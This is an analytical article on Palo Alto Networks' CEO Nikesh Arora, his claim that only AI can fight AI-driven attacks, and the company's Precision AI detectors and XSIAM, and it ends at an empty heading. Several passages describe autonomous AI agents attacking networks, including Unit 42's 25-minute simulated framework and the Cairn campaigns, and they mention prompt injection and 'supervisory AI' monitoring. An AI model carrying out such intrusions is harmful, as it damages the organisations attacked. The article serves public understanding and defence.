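# Nikesh Arora's "fight AI with AI" case and Palo Alto Networks' Precision AI

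## Why does Arora say that only AI can fight AI?

Nikesh Arora is the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, a Californian company that sells software and equipment to protect computer systems. He argues that attackers now use artificial intelligence, which makes them too fast for human defenders, and that only defences that also run on AI can keep up. Palo Alto Networks sells such defences. In May 2024 it gave the machine learning and generative AI in its products one brand name, Precision AI, and Arora has made this case to customers and investors ever since.

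Before he took the job in 2018, he had spent a decade at Google as chief business officer, according to Sequoia Capital's early 2025 podcast *Palo Alto Networks’s Nikesh Arora*. He then worked at SoftBank, Masayoshi Son's Japanese investment group, and had no experience in security, according to South Park Commons' *The AI Cybersecurity Crisis Is Here*. The Israeli entrepreneur Nir Zuk and others founded the company in 2005 to make firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. It has more than 70,000 customers, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *$375 billion CEO vouches for AI*, put its market value at $373 billion.

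### How an attack unfolds

A typical ransomware attack begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker looks for a way in, such as a server that nobody has updated, a leaked password, or an employee who might open a convincing email. Once inside, the attacker runs code, sets up a second entry point in case someone finds the first, and maps the network to find accounts with more privileges and data worth stealing. The attacker then copies that data to a machine they control, a step called exfiltration. They usually also encrypt the victim's files and demand money both to unlock them and to keep the stolen data private.

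Little of this requires sophisticated malware. Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, found that passwords, access tokens and other forms of identity played a part in 90% of the cases in its 2026 report. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president there, told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers with valid credentials log in rather than break in.

The people who try to catch intruders work in a security operations centre (SOC). Computers, firewalls and programs send the SOC a running record of their activity, called telemetry. Software picks out suspicious patterns and raises alerts. An analyst then decides whether an alert is real or a false positive (a harmless event that looks like an attack), works out what else the intruder has touched, and cuts off the affected machines or accounts. This takes analysts time, and alerts queue. Palo Alto Networks' *When Security Becomes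 an Afterthought* (2026), a blog post based on an interview with Arora, says the industry had come to accept taking four days to detect and repair an incident.

### From slogan to argument

"The only way to fight AI is with AI," Arora said at the San Francisco event that launched Precision AI. CRN's *Palo Alto Networks CEO Nikesh Arora* reported that he had just told the audience the company was protecting customers with the same cutting-edge technology it feared attackers would use against them. These remarks gave only part of his reasoning, and the rest came later, chiefly in the Sequoia podcast and in Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

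Arora's case starts with the time AI saves attackers. An attacker who gets stuck can ask a model without guardrails what to try next. In the example Arora gave Sequoia, options A and B have failed, so the attacker gives the model the target's response and it suggests option C. This saves hours of research and shortens the time between entry and theft. Arora argues that most defenders have not sped up comparably. He told investors in June 2026 that the typical company still needs days just to identify a breach.

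Arora also cites an old security maxim that attackers have to be right only once, while defenders have to be right every time. If theft takes minutes, a human response takes days, and a single miss lets an attacker in, then people can't be involved in every decision. Detection and response have to happen in seconds or minutes, which Arora says requires AI.

The maxim supports Arora's case less than he suggests. It holds at the edge of a network, where an attacker needs only one way in. Once inside, the attacker has to get through every later stage unnoticed, while the defender needs to detect the attack at only one of them. The maxim is therefore a good argument for monitoring the inside of a network, but a weaker one for using AI to do it.

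Arora has drawn the first of those conclusions himself. By early 2025 he was telling Sequoia that defenders need the logs from every system a company runs to spot odd behaviour by an intruder who is already inside, even though a firewall company would naturally advise blocking attackers at the perimeter. He was blunter on stage in December 2025, saying, "Don't spend all your money in protection" (Axios, *Palo Alto Networks CEO says AI demands a new focus*). He told companies to spend it on detection and remediation, since protection means reinforcing everything all the time.

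By June 2026, Arora had shifted his emphasis again. He told investors that finding flaws was only a first step, and that only real-time defence in the path of live traffic could shield systems that nobody had patched yet. Firewalls do that kind of inspection, and the company's bookings for new ones had just risen by nearly 40% in a year. The two positions are compatible, since a customer can monitor activity inside its network and also block attacks at the edge, but the argument accommodates everything the company makes.

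### The 25-minute attack

The most important number in Arora's case is 25 minutes, the time Unit 42 took to complete a simulated ransomware attack, from first compromise to data theft, using AI at every stage. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) describes the simulation and the framework of AI agents that the researchers were developing. These agents are programs that plan and act in several steps without a person directing each one. In the researchers' design, a specialist agent handles each stage of an attack: reconnaissance, getting in, running code, keeping a foothold, avoiding detection, mapping the network and removing the data. An agent that is blocked prompts itself for another route. In their example of the last stage, an agent smuggling documents out through a Slack bot loses that channel halfway and switches to a file-sharing service.

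The researchers called this a hundredfold increase in speed. That figure holds when compared with their average for real cases in 2024, which was two days, or 2,880 minutes. But the experiment provides limited evidence, because they did not describe the target network, give the number of runs, or say whether any defenders were trying to stop the agents.

The test is also older than Arora made it sound. He told investors in June 2026 that his researchers had done this "earlier this year", but Unit 42 published the result on 14 May 2025. Unless the team repeated the exercise and got exactly the same figure, he was citing a test more than a year old. The models of 2026 are far stronger, though, so a new run might well be quicker.

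More troubling, the company's marketing presented the simulated result as a fact about real attacks. In a September 2025 post on ransomware, Palo Alto Networks (2025) wrote that some attacks finish in as little as 25 minutes, and linked the claim to a set of predictions from November 2024. Palo Alto Networks' *The 25-Minute Ransomware Attack* (2026) says ransomware attacks "now" finish in that time. The February 2026 post with the four-day figure repeats the claim and credits it to Unit 42 research, but omits that the 25-minute attack was simulated.

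Attackers typically took about two days to steal data in 2024, and defenders typically take four days to detect and repair an incident, which makes defenders slower by a factor of two. Even that comparison somewhat overstates the attackers' advantage, because a defender can interrupt a theft long before the repairs are complete. Comparing the four days with the 25-minute attack makes defenders look slower by a factor of 230, but the 25 minutes come from a single staged attack and cover only the time until the theft, while the four days are typical of real incidents at ordinary companies and include repairing the damage.

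Real cases still support the premise, in a milder form. Unit 42 put the average time to data theft at nine days in 2021. In one in five of the cases behind its 2025 report, attackers took less than an hour. In its 2026 report, which IT Brief New Zealand says draws on more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries, the fastest intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, four times as fast as a year earlier. That figure probably describes the quickest group of cases rather than a record, since so many thefts took under an hour the year before. All of these numbers come from victims who called in an incident-response team, so they leave out attacks that a decent defence stopped.

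At least one documented intrusion by AI agents can now be compared with the simulation. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used autonomous agents to breach a company's network within hours. Unit 42 told CyberScoop that the attacker in what appears to be the same case exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses in under ten hours. That is much slower than the simulation's 25 minutes, though the attack was far broader, and it is still faster than a SOC that needs days.

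### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 Arora ran an unreleased version of Mythos against Palo Alto Networks' own systems. Mythos is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time, that Anthropic aims at advanced coding and security work. According to Garfinkle (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks' Nikesh Arora is building a defense*, it found weaknesses at a speed and scale that convinced Arora the field had changed permanently. He also saw it as "the best marketing moment for the cybersecurity industry in history". He later told investors that models of this kind can run an attack from start to finish.

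A test run with the network owner's permission does not show that criminals can do the same. In April, Unit 42 estimated that attackers would have similar capabilities within a year. Five months later, Rubin told CyberScoop that the early waves of attacks had arrived.

Arora likes to cite a campaign that Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) made public in November. The attackers paired Chinese AI models with Cairn, free software that coordinates AI agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with permission to find its flaws. On stage in December, Arora spoke of "one hacker trying to attack 19 companies at the same time". Unit 42's estimate is looser, as Lichtenberg notes, with one person or a handful hitting at least 19 organisations within two weeks. "Trying" also understates the attack, because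 the attackers gained access or data at ten of the organisations, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*. According to Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, at least three groups had been using Cairn by October.

This is better evidence for Arora than the simulation, but more for scale than for speed. A very small team got into ten organisations in a fortnight, and it hardly matters whether each one took 25 minutes or a day.

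Other Cairn attacks look much less frightening. In *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, Greig (2026) describes Cairn's full history, which Amazon's security team found on a server where an attacker had left it open to view. The operator supplied the addresses of university servers and a plain-language goal, and the agents chose every step. One attempt failed after 148 actions over 16 hours, and another failed after the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of login details. But the agents may also have discovered a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists yet.

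The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on security, is the most useful source here because it has no product to sell. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from November 2026, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. This is almost exactly Arora's premise. But Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attacks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier tool. Good standard practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

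Unit 42 had reached a similar view in May 2025, in the post that introduced the 25-minute attack. Its researchers wrote that AI was still an amplifier for traditional techniques and that the basic strategies for detecting and responding to attacks still applied.

### Does a fast attack call for an AI defence?

Arora's evidence that AI could counter attacks that fast is a claim about penetration testing. He told investors in June that, with early access to the leading labs' newest models, Palo Alto Networks did the equivalent of a year's testing in less than three weeks. That is a speed-up of about seventeen times, and nothing in the NCSC's findings makes it implausible.

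The discovery of flaws got faster, but somebody still has to fix them, and fixing a flaw in advance is a different job from stopping an intruder who is already exploiting one. Stopping an intruder means judging ambiguous behaviour within seconds and acting on that judgement, at the risk of cutting off a legitimate user or a whole factory. On the same call, Arora said that frontier models used for security often have false-positive rates of up to 25%, which forces people to step in and "destroys the speed advantage of automation". He takes that as a reason to buy a system fed by his company's own sensors, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that machine-speed response is ready to run unsupervised. In December, at the same event where he said that defenders were winning, he told the audience he would be "cautious of letting agents have agency just yet".

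David Chismon of the NCSC describes the difficulty more generally in *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), starting from security researcher Halvar Flake's saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems political. An attacker needs a working exploit, but a defender who wants to take a server offline needs the agreement of everyone who depends on it, and a faster model doesn't make that agreement easier to get. Chismon thinks defenders can still benefit a good deal from AI agents, but in different ways from attackers. Martin also reports Chismon's warning that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on.

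The security writer Bruce Schneier had made much the same forecast on 11 February 2026, two months before Arora's test of Mythos. In *How AI can boost defenders*, an interview that Rosenblatt (2026) edited for Google Cloud (another seller of security products), Schneier says that attackers gain first because the world runs on old code full of holes and because attackers have no bureaucracy or procurement department. He had not yet seen good defensive AI tools. In the long run he bets on the defenders, partly because a fixed flaw is gone for good, and he imagines software companies building AI flaw-finders into the tools they use to write code. He also expects defenders to match attackers' speed eventually. Schneier therefore expects roughly the same outcome as Arora, but a good part of his optimism depends on software having fewer holes to attack.

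Even Arora partly concedes that AI helps attackers more in the short term. When Sequoia's interviewers asked him whether it was helping the bad guys more, he joked that "we can always sell our book", meaning that customers who had installed Palo Alto Networks' product could keep up with the attackers. He then admitted that not everybody had it.

The obvious alternative to what Arora prescribes is to take cheaper, more routine measures, such as installing updates promptly, taking forgotten servers off the internet and requiring a second proof of identity at login. If the NCSC is right that such measures would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen, then the word "only" in Arora's slogan is wrong for most of the attacks organisations currently face.

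But AI is making the dull work harder too. Attackers start scanning for a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes, according to *Fight back faster* (2026). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has warned of a "patch wave", in which AI finds so many flaws that fixes arrive in bulk; ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) relayed the warning in May. The NCSC went further on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. It advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Few organisations can patch that quickly by hand, and patching doesn't help against a true zero-day.

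So the basic practice that the NCSC recommends may also need automation, and the British government is planning for that. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a national system of AI agents for government networks and critical infrastructure, which the NCSC justifies by the prospect of attackers who "move at machine speed". This supports Arora's case, and the NCSC has no products to sell. However, the agents' main task would be to find and fix weaknesses, the use of AI with the strongest evidence behind it. This differs from the split-second blocking that Arora told investors would decide the battle.

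### Why Arora does not expect AI to slow down

Arora also rejects the alternative of slowing the development of tools that attackers could use. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Arora first dismissed it on social media as a "ninja move". He thought the labs wanted sympathy from regulators and protection from liability. Later that month he called a slowdown "unrealistic" because "not everybody is going to pace themselves" (Constantin, 2026). He argued that some developers would move ahead anyway, so it would be a mistake to hold back the frontier labs, which he considers the most responsible. He also doubted that the United States and China would agree on AI safety any time soon.

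If nobody can hold back the models that attackers use, as Arora argues, a company can control only its own defence. The Cairn campaign gives him some support, since its operators used freely available software and Chinese models that a pause among American labs would not have affected. But a slowdown could help defenders even if it did not bind everyone. Unit 42 had expected a year to pass between Mythos and the first comparable attacks, but saw them after five months. If slower frontier development lengthened that interval, even to less than a year, defenders would have more time to patch and to reduce their own AI's false-positive rate from 25%. Arora has a stake in the answer. He said in December that the labs' warnings about AI and hacking had been so persuasive that "business is great for us".

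## What is Precision AI, and how does it work?

The Precision AI brand covers many separate programs, from web filters to chat assistants. In its launch press release of 7 May 2024, Palo Alto Networks (2024) described it as a proprietary system that combines machine learning, deep learning and generative AI. All three learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. In ordinary machine learning, engineers usually choose which features of a file or web page the software measures. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, which can find useful features in raw text or code on their own. Generative AI produces new text or code, and includes the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots.

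### What the company launched

The company grouped its announcements under three aims. Under the one closest to Arora's argument, "Counter AI with AI", it sold a bundle of four subscriptions for the firewalls in its network platform, Strata. Advanced URL Filtering checks web addresses and pages, and Advanced WildFire checks files. Advanced Threat Prevention looks for attempts to exploit flaws and for messages between malware and its operator. Advanced DNS Security monitors the lookups that turn a website's name into a numerical address, because an attacker who tampers with them can send visitors somewhere else.

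"Secure AI by Design" was about protecting the AI that customers themselves use. AI Access Security lets a company see and control which AI tools its employees use. AI Runtime Security protects the AI applications a company builds, for example against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Prisma Cloud, the platform for cloud systems, gained AI Security Posture Management, which finds a customer's AI models and flags unsafe settings. It also gained two more general features, one that traces the paths an attacker could take through a cloud system and one that estimates the "blast radius", meaning how far the damage from an initial break-in could spread. None of these tools makes a defender react faster, so they have little bearing on Arora's case about speed.

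To simplify security, the company built three AI assistants, called copilots, for Strata, Prisma Cloud and Cortex. Cortex is the platform for the SOC, and its copilot works inside XSIAM, the company's main product for SOC analysts. In a release about the copilots, Palo Alto Networks (2024) said that analysts could ask one in plain language whether a newly announced flaw affected their organization, or tell it to start a complicated repair. Lee Klarich, then chief product officer, thought some rivals had merely connected a language model to a product and added a text box. He presented copilots that can carry out tasks as a step towards "autonomous security", according to CRN's *Palo Alto Networks To ‘Change How Cybersecurity Is Done’ With AI Launch* (2024).

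At launch, customers could not yet buy much of this. CRN reported that the copilots and the three tools for protecting AI were in beta and expected to be generally released in July. The company described the copilots as in "private preview" and, in its main press release, expected the new products to be generally available by the end of October.

### Old technology under a new name

The detection technology was available immediately because most of it already existed. Palo Alto Networks wrote in its launch-day blog post, *Accelerating Real Time Security Outcomes with Precision AI* (2024), that Precision AI powered "all of the existing and new capabilities" it had. It added that its products had included AI for more than a decade. Klarich said the company's use of AI began with malware analysis over ten years earlier.

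Two editions of one data sheet show the renaming. In November 2022, Palo Alto Networks' *Advanced URL Filtering* credited the service's real-time analysis to "patent-pending inline deep learning technology". By October 2024, the company had changed this to "patent-pending Precision AI technology". In both editions, the company promises a verdict in less than 100 milliseconds and 40% more threats stopped than with a traditional database. The 40% figure should have changed if the additions made in those two years had improved detection, so either they made little difference or, more likely, nobody measured again.

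File scanning has a similar history. Palo Alto Networks' *WildFire Inline ML* introduced machine learning on the firewall as a new feature in an earlier version of its software. The current manual page, *Advanced WildFire Inline ML*, describes the method in almost the same words under the heading "Powered by Precision AI". The feature now covers more file types, including Microsoft Office documents.

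Klarich told CRN that machine learning and deep learning were "still the most precise ways to do security", and that the arrival of generative AI was no reason to discard them. These older methods classify files, links and traffic as harmless or malicious. He said generative AI added a way to predict how attacks would evolve.

An experiment by Unit 42 shows how such prediction can work. The researchers used an LLM to rewrite malicious JavaScript, the code that runs inside web pages, repeatedly, checking each time that the script still did the same thing. Far fewer of the antivirus products on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files with many such products, recognised the rewritten scripts. The researchers then retrained their own detector, a conventional classifier, on tens of thousands of these scripts and added it to Advanced URL Filtering, where they say it finds thousands of new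 malicious pages a week.

Generative AI also explains verdicts to people. *No More Guessing* (Toman, 2025) describes how Palo Alto Networks tests AI-written explanations of suspected malware. When experts have already written good explanations, software scores how closely the AI's version matches theirs in meaning. Otherwise, another language model can evaluate the explanation, or a smaller model trained on matching and mismatched pairs of code and explanation can score it. Toman, who writes for the company, acknowledges that an LLM produces the most likely text, which may not be the best answer, and that nobody can yet fully explain why a given model reached its decision.

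### Following one unknown page

In November 2024, Palo Alto Networks' filters caught phishing scripts that had not yet appeared on VirusTotal. An LLM had apparently written them, and they looked like ordinary web code. The company's *Stopping AI-Powered Threats* shows one that sent victims' login details to the messaging service Telegram.

When an employee clicks a link to a page like that, the firewall first compares the address with the customer's own categories, then with lists from outside sources, and finally with Palo Alto Networks' predefined categories, according to the company's *How Advanced URL Filtering Works*. This is the web version of signature matching, which recognizes attacks that somebody has already caught. It is quick and rarely wrong, but a page that went up ten minutes ago won't be on any list yet.

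If the customer has switched on inline inspection, a machine learning model on the firewall can then examine the page for signs of phishing or malicious JavaScript. When the page contains something suspicious, the firewall also forwards the website's response to Palo Alto Networks' cloud, where larger deep learning detectors analyse it, according to the company's *Inline Deep Learning Analysis for Advanced URL Filtering*.

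Palo Alto Networks' *Engineers at Work* describes how an older detector classified the scripts on a page as malicious or harmless. The company's engineers turned each script into 128 numbers, called features, and used them to train a "random forest" of 25 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the numbers and votes for malicious or harmless. The share of trees voting malicious can serve as a score, and if it passes a chosen threshold, the software treats the script as malicious.

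Many phishing pages now hide their fake login form until the visitor has clicked through several steps, so Unit 42 trained a deep learning model, PhishingJS, on the JavaScript in the page. It finds an extra 15,000 phishing addresses a week. That is a modest addition to the 347,000 new malicious pages Palo Alto Networks says it identifies every day, but older methods tend to miss the pages it finds.

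Attackers can also pad a malicious script with harmless code until a classifier labels it safe. To counter this, Unit 42 developed a training method called Innocent Until Proven Guilty, meant to stop the padding from making a script seem safer. According to a Unit 42 post about hacked websites, the resulting model checks both live traffic and pages that the company's crawlers (programs that visit websites automatically) have already collected.

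The score puts the page in a category, such as phishing. Settings the customer has already chosen then determine what happens next. A company can block every suspected phishing page, or show a warning and let the employee continue. Unknown files go through much the same process, with a separate model for each file type.

Klarich gave CRN two reasons for doing this on live traffic. It can protect "patient zero", the first victim of a new attack, whereas a signature protects only later targets. It also defeats cloaking, in which a malicious site shows a harmless page to a security company's crawler and the real attack to everyone else.

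He illustrated the need with the 2.3 million new attacks that the company detects each day, but the company also says it blocks 11.3 billion attacks a day. Even if every new attack turned up a hundred times on its first day, new attacks would make up about 2% of what it blocks. Lists and signatures could in principle handle most of the rest. The small percentage doesn't make inline inspection pointless, because the few attacks that no list contains may do the most damage.

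Palo Alto Networks' documentation does not explain what makes a page suspicious enough to send to the cloud, so customers cannot tell which pages the deep learning detectors there will miss. The documentation describes the route a page takes but omits the current detectors' thresholds and false-positive rates, so customers cannot learn from it how often the final verdict is wrong.

### How precise is it?

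A lower threshold for flagging events catches more attacks but also flags more harmless events, so any threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms. Because attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even when only a tiny fraction of harmless events is flagged.

Take an invented network with 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events, which sounds excellent. It will probably catch all 10 attacks. But 0.1% of the other 999,990 events is about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is right. Statisticians call this share the detector's precision:

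precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms) = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Real detectors can do better. The JavaScript detector with 128 features caught 92% of malicious scripts with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021) states that malware detection often needs a false-positive rate of 0.01% or lower. Its best type of model caught 80% of malware at a rate of 0.001%, compared with 69% for earlier methods. These rates give the following results for the invented network.

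| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| JavaScript detector, Palo Alto Networks | 9.2 | 100 | 8% |
| Best model type, Nguyen and colleagues | 8 | 10 | 44% |

The last two rows come from tests on different data, so they don't show that one detector is better than the other. They do show that greater precision can come with missed attacks. In the bottom row, nearly half the alarms are right, but two of the ten attacks get through.

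Sometimes no threshold can prevent false alarms and still catch malware. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 harmless files that a commercial detector of malicious macros (small programs inside documents) kept flagging across versions. Most came from two widely used business finance tools, whose large, complicated macros behaved a lot like malware. Raising the threshold enough to stop these false alarms would have let almost every file through.

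In its 2024 data sheet, Palo Alto Networks wrote that Precision AI must be "as close to 100% accurate as possible". Accuracy is the wrong goal here, because software that never raised an alarm on the invented network would be 99.999% accurate and useless. The company's engineers had warned in their older post that accuracy on test data is not always very informative. A buyer needs to know the product's precision on a network like their own, and the data sheet does not include it.

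An interviewer suggested to Arora that the worst outcome of AI's guesswork was a false positive. Arora replied that false positives are dangerous in his business because they disrupt a customer's work, and that a missed attack means a breach. He then said that Palo Alto Networks had "patented the term" and that Precision AI "is not allowed to hallucinate" (Albergotti (2024), in *Silicon Valley veteran Nikesh Arora on tech's role in government*).

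The launch press release lists Precision AI as a trademark, which protects a name rather than an invention. Palo Alto Networks also holds patents on some of the underlying technology. *Deep learning for malicious URL classification* (Kutt, Peng and colleagues, 2024), one of these patents, covers the use of the Innocent Until Proven Guilty method on web addresses.

Hallucination usually means that a generative model makes something up and presents it as fact. A classifier that only sorts pages into categories can't do that, so in one sense Arora is right about the detectors. But they can still be wrong, and the distinction hardly matters to an employee locked out of a harmless website. Palo Alto Networks also includes generative AI in its definition of Precision AI. The company's copilots and written explanations can hallucinate, and nobody can simply forbid that, so there is good reason for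 the tests that Toman describes.

### Letting the software act

For years, inline filters have blocked web pages without asking anyone. That works partly because a mistake usually does little harm. An employee can't open one page and complains. Elsewhere, as Arora told investors on the June 2026 earnings call, "one wrong enforcement decision can take down a global production network".

Arora gave the 25% error rate for frontier models on the same call. He named no models or tests, but his answer to an analyst made clear that he meant a model is wrong one time in four when it reports a vulnerability. That is a precision of 75% in the statistical sense, well above anything in the table. If the models instead flagged a quarter of all harmless events, the invented network would produce about 250,000 false alarms. Arora's figure is also about finding flaws in software, so it doesn't measure how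 well a model would identify an intruder in live traffic.

Automatic repair still has a serious problem. Arora pointed out that an AI that trusts its own reports could try to patch something that was working. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* that by November Arora was blaming rushed patches and configuration changes for part of the recent wave of outages at large companies and governments, though he did not say which ones.

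Two years after the copilots' launch, autonomous security was still some way off. Palo Alto Networks had AI agents running in XSIAM by June 2026, but Arora said that much of the automation consisted of fixed workflows, which perform the same steps every time. Customers wanted to "see, observe, and approve" what the agents did. In December he explained his own caution by noting that chatbots give different answers when someone rephrases a question slightly. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying, "I don't think we're at that level of precision."

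However, Arora doesn't think people can keep approving agents' requests. If a company runs 10,000 agents overnight, somebody will spend the morning approving their requests, probably without reading them. He proposes "supervisory AI", a model that monitors other models. On 18 November 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced an agreement to buy Applied Compute for $4.5 billion in shares. The startup helps businesses train open-weight models, which a customer can download, adapt and run on its own machines. Palo Alto Networks expects to complete the purchase by the end of April 2027.

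Arora told analysts that he can't reliably supervise an application somebody else trained, because he doesn't know how it is supposed to behave. He therefore wants one team to train the application and its supervisor together. This is plausible, since a supervisor has to know what normal behaviour looks like. But if the team overlooks a danger when training the application, it may well overlook it again when training the supervisor. Arora also has a commercial motive beyond security, because he wants to earn money from customers' use of AI models, a business he thinks could outgrow everything the company does today.

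A supervisor is also a detector, so the same arithmetic applies. If each of those 10,000 agents took 100 actions overnight, and 10 of the million actions were harmful, a supervisor as good as the invented detector would wrongly stop about 1,000 harmless ones. That is much better than asking a person to approve a million actions, but somebody would still have to find the 10 harmful actions among the 1,000 false alarms or leave the supervisor's mistakes uncorrected.

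## Why does Arora call security a data problem?

A detector can assess only the behaviour it has records of. Arora came to Palo Alto Networks believing that real-time security was a "data problem", according to CRN's *CEO Nikesh Arora*, an interview from his fifth year in the job. He starts from the fact that signatures can't be used to recognise a zero-day attack or an intruder who logs in with a stolen password. But Arora expects any intruder to do something unusual sooner or later, and software can look for that.

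Software has to learn what is normal before it can find unusual behaviour, which is why Arora told Sequoia Capital that defenders need logs from every system. The defender with logs from the most systems should therefore detect the most. By June 2026 he had added a commercial reason, telling investors that once everybody can use the same frontier models, the advantage shifts to whoever has the best data to feed them.

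The argument is weakest where it assumes that an intruder will stand out "sooner or later". A patient intruder who opens only the files that the stolen account's owner usually opens may never do so.

### The SolarWinds example

Arora gave Albergotti the SolarWinds attack as an example. In 2020, investigators discovered that state-backed hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which gave them a way into many of its customers at once. The product was software that customers ran on their own servers, though Arora called it a piece of hardware.

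Palo Alto Networks had one of these servers. Its behaviour analysis had learned that the server never contacted anything outside the company, so when the server suddenly tried to, Palo Alto Networks blocked the connection. The company asked the vendor about it, and the vendor said nothing was wrong. Palo Alto Networks then hired outside investigators, who eventually established that there had been a hack. This account of the company's success comes from the company itself, four years later.

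If the account is accurate, it is a good argument for looking at behaviour, since no signature for the attack existed, but a much weaker one for collecting everything. Palo Alto Networks needed only a record of one machine's outgoing connections, and a firewall rule that barred the server from contacting the outside would have had the same effect. The case was also unusually easy because any outside connection from that server was suspicious, whereas an employee's laptop contacts new websites every day. Even here, the software only detected something odd, and people had to find out what it meant.

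Patterns of normal behaviour can also be corrupted or go out of date. Nir Zuk, the company's founder, told VentureBeat in 2024 that its models spend time learning a customer's normal activity before they look for departures from it. He added that attackers must not be allowed to "gaslight" the models, for instance by getting them used to the attackers' presence. Normal activity is changing quickly. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Arora said traffic from AI agents on one of its network services had grown ninefold in nine months. A model that had learned only how people behave would treat much of that traffic as abnormal.

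### From SIEM to XSIAM

Most large companies already collect a lot of this data in a SIEM (security information and event management) system. A SIEM stores logs from many sources and usually applies fixed rules to them, but an analyst has to think of the right search to find anything the rules miss. XSIAM, which Palo Alto Networks introduced in October 2022, joins these logs and analyses them as they arrive.

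Suppose an employee's account logs in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar laptop and starts sending five terabytes of files to a private server. The identity system records the login, software on the laptop records the device, and the firewall records the transfer. A SIEM may hold all three records without anybody connecting them. XSIAM is meant to link them by user and time, compare them with the employee's usual activity, and show the analyst a single incident. It can also run a prepared script that suspends the account.

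By 2024 XSIAM had about 1,400 machine learning models for detecting different attacks. Zuk said former military and intelligence hackers had turned their experience into these models, which use conventional machine learning rather than LLMs. He wanted the software to investigate every event as if it were an attack, which no human team could do.

Arora presented his own company as the first proof. Its SOC had received 67,000 alerts a week. He told CRN that a new version of its detection and response software had cut them by a factor of 50, and its automation product by another factor of eight, which would leave about 170. The average time to respond to a breach had fallen from 20 days when he arrived to under a minute. However, he credited both cuts in alerts to products other than XSIAM, so they don't show how much joining the data helped. The cuts are also an improvement only if the alerts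 removed were false.

In May 2025 Arora predicted that "new age players" would replace the traditional SIEM within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030, as CRN reported. XSIAM customers were then paying more than $1 million a year on average. Some of XSIAM's growth came from customers of IBM's QRadar, a SIEM. Palo Alto Networks paid $500 million for QRadar's cloud version in September 2024 and has been moving its customers to XSIAM since. By September 2026 XSIAM had more than 1,000 customers, under 2% of the company's total.

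### What "under 10 minutes" could mean

On Palo Alto Networks' earnings call of 2 June 2026, Arora said that the company had more than 125 million sensors on networks, devices and cloud systems, which sent it over 17 petabytes (17 million gigabytes) of telemetry a day. Later in the same remarks he said that XSIAM alone processes 17 petabytes, so either nearly all the telemetry passes through XSIAM or one of the descriptions is imprecise. On its call of 18 November, Palo Alto Networks (2026) said that XSIAM took in just over 20 petabytes a day. These figures measure how much data customers send, and only tests can establish how many attacks the software finds in it.

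Arora considered response time more significant. In June he said that a majority of XSIAM's 740 customers were responding to threats in under 10 minutes, down from days or weeks. By September he no longer limited the claim to a majority, saying that customers who standardise on XSIAM reduce their mean time to respond to less than 10 minutes. He did not define the measure either time.

Response time depends on when the measurement starts. If an attacker breaks in on Monday morning, XSIAM raises an alert on Wednesday morning and the SOC contains the attack eight minutes later, the response time is eight minutes measured from the alert and two days measured from the break-in. Zuk described mean time to *detect* as starting at the break-in, and investigators have to work out afterwards when that happened. If Arora's response time starts only when the software detects something, it leaves out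 the period in which fast attackers do their damage.

The choice of incidents matters as much. Imagine that a SOC handles 1,000 incidents, of which software closes 990 trivial ones in a minute each, while the 10 serious ones take 12 hours each:

mean time to respond = (990 × 1 + 10 × 720) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 8 minutes

This SOC would beat Arora's figure even though every serious intruder had half a day to work. Its median would look even better, at one minute. A useful figure would cover serious incidents separately and include the slowest cases.

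It is also hard to measure how much customers have improved. Zuk said in 2024 that the vast majority of the company's customers and prospective customers did not measure their detection and response times, so many of those who now respond in minutes may have no record of how long they took before. Customers may also hire analysts or rewrite their procedures when they buy XSIAM, which could account for some of the improvement. And even if a "majority" respond within 10 minutes, hundreds may take longer. The improvement may well be real and large, since software closes routine cases much faster than people do. But a buyer can't learn from Arora's figure how long a serious intruder would go unchallenged.

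### More data, one place, one vendor

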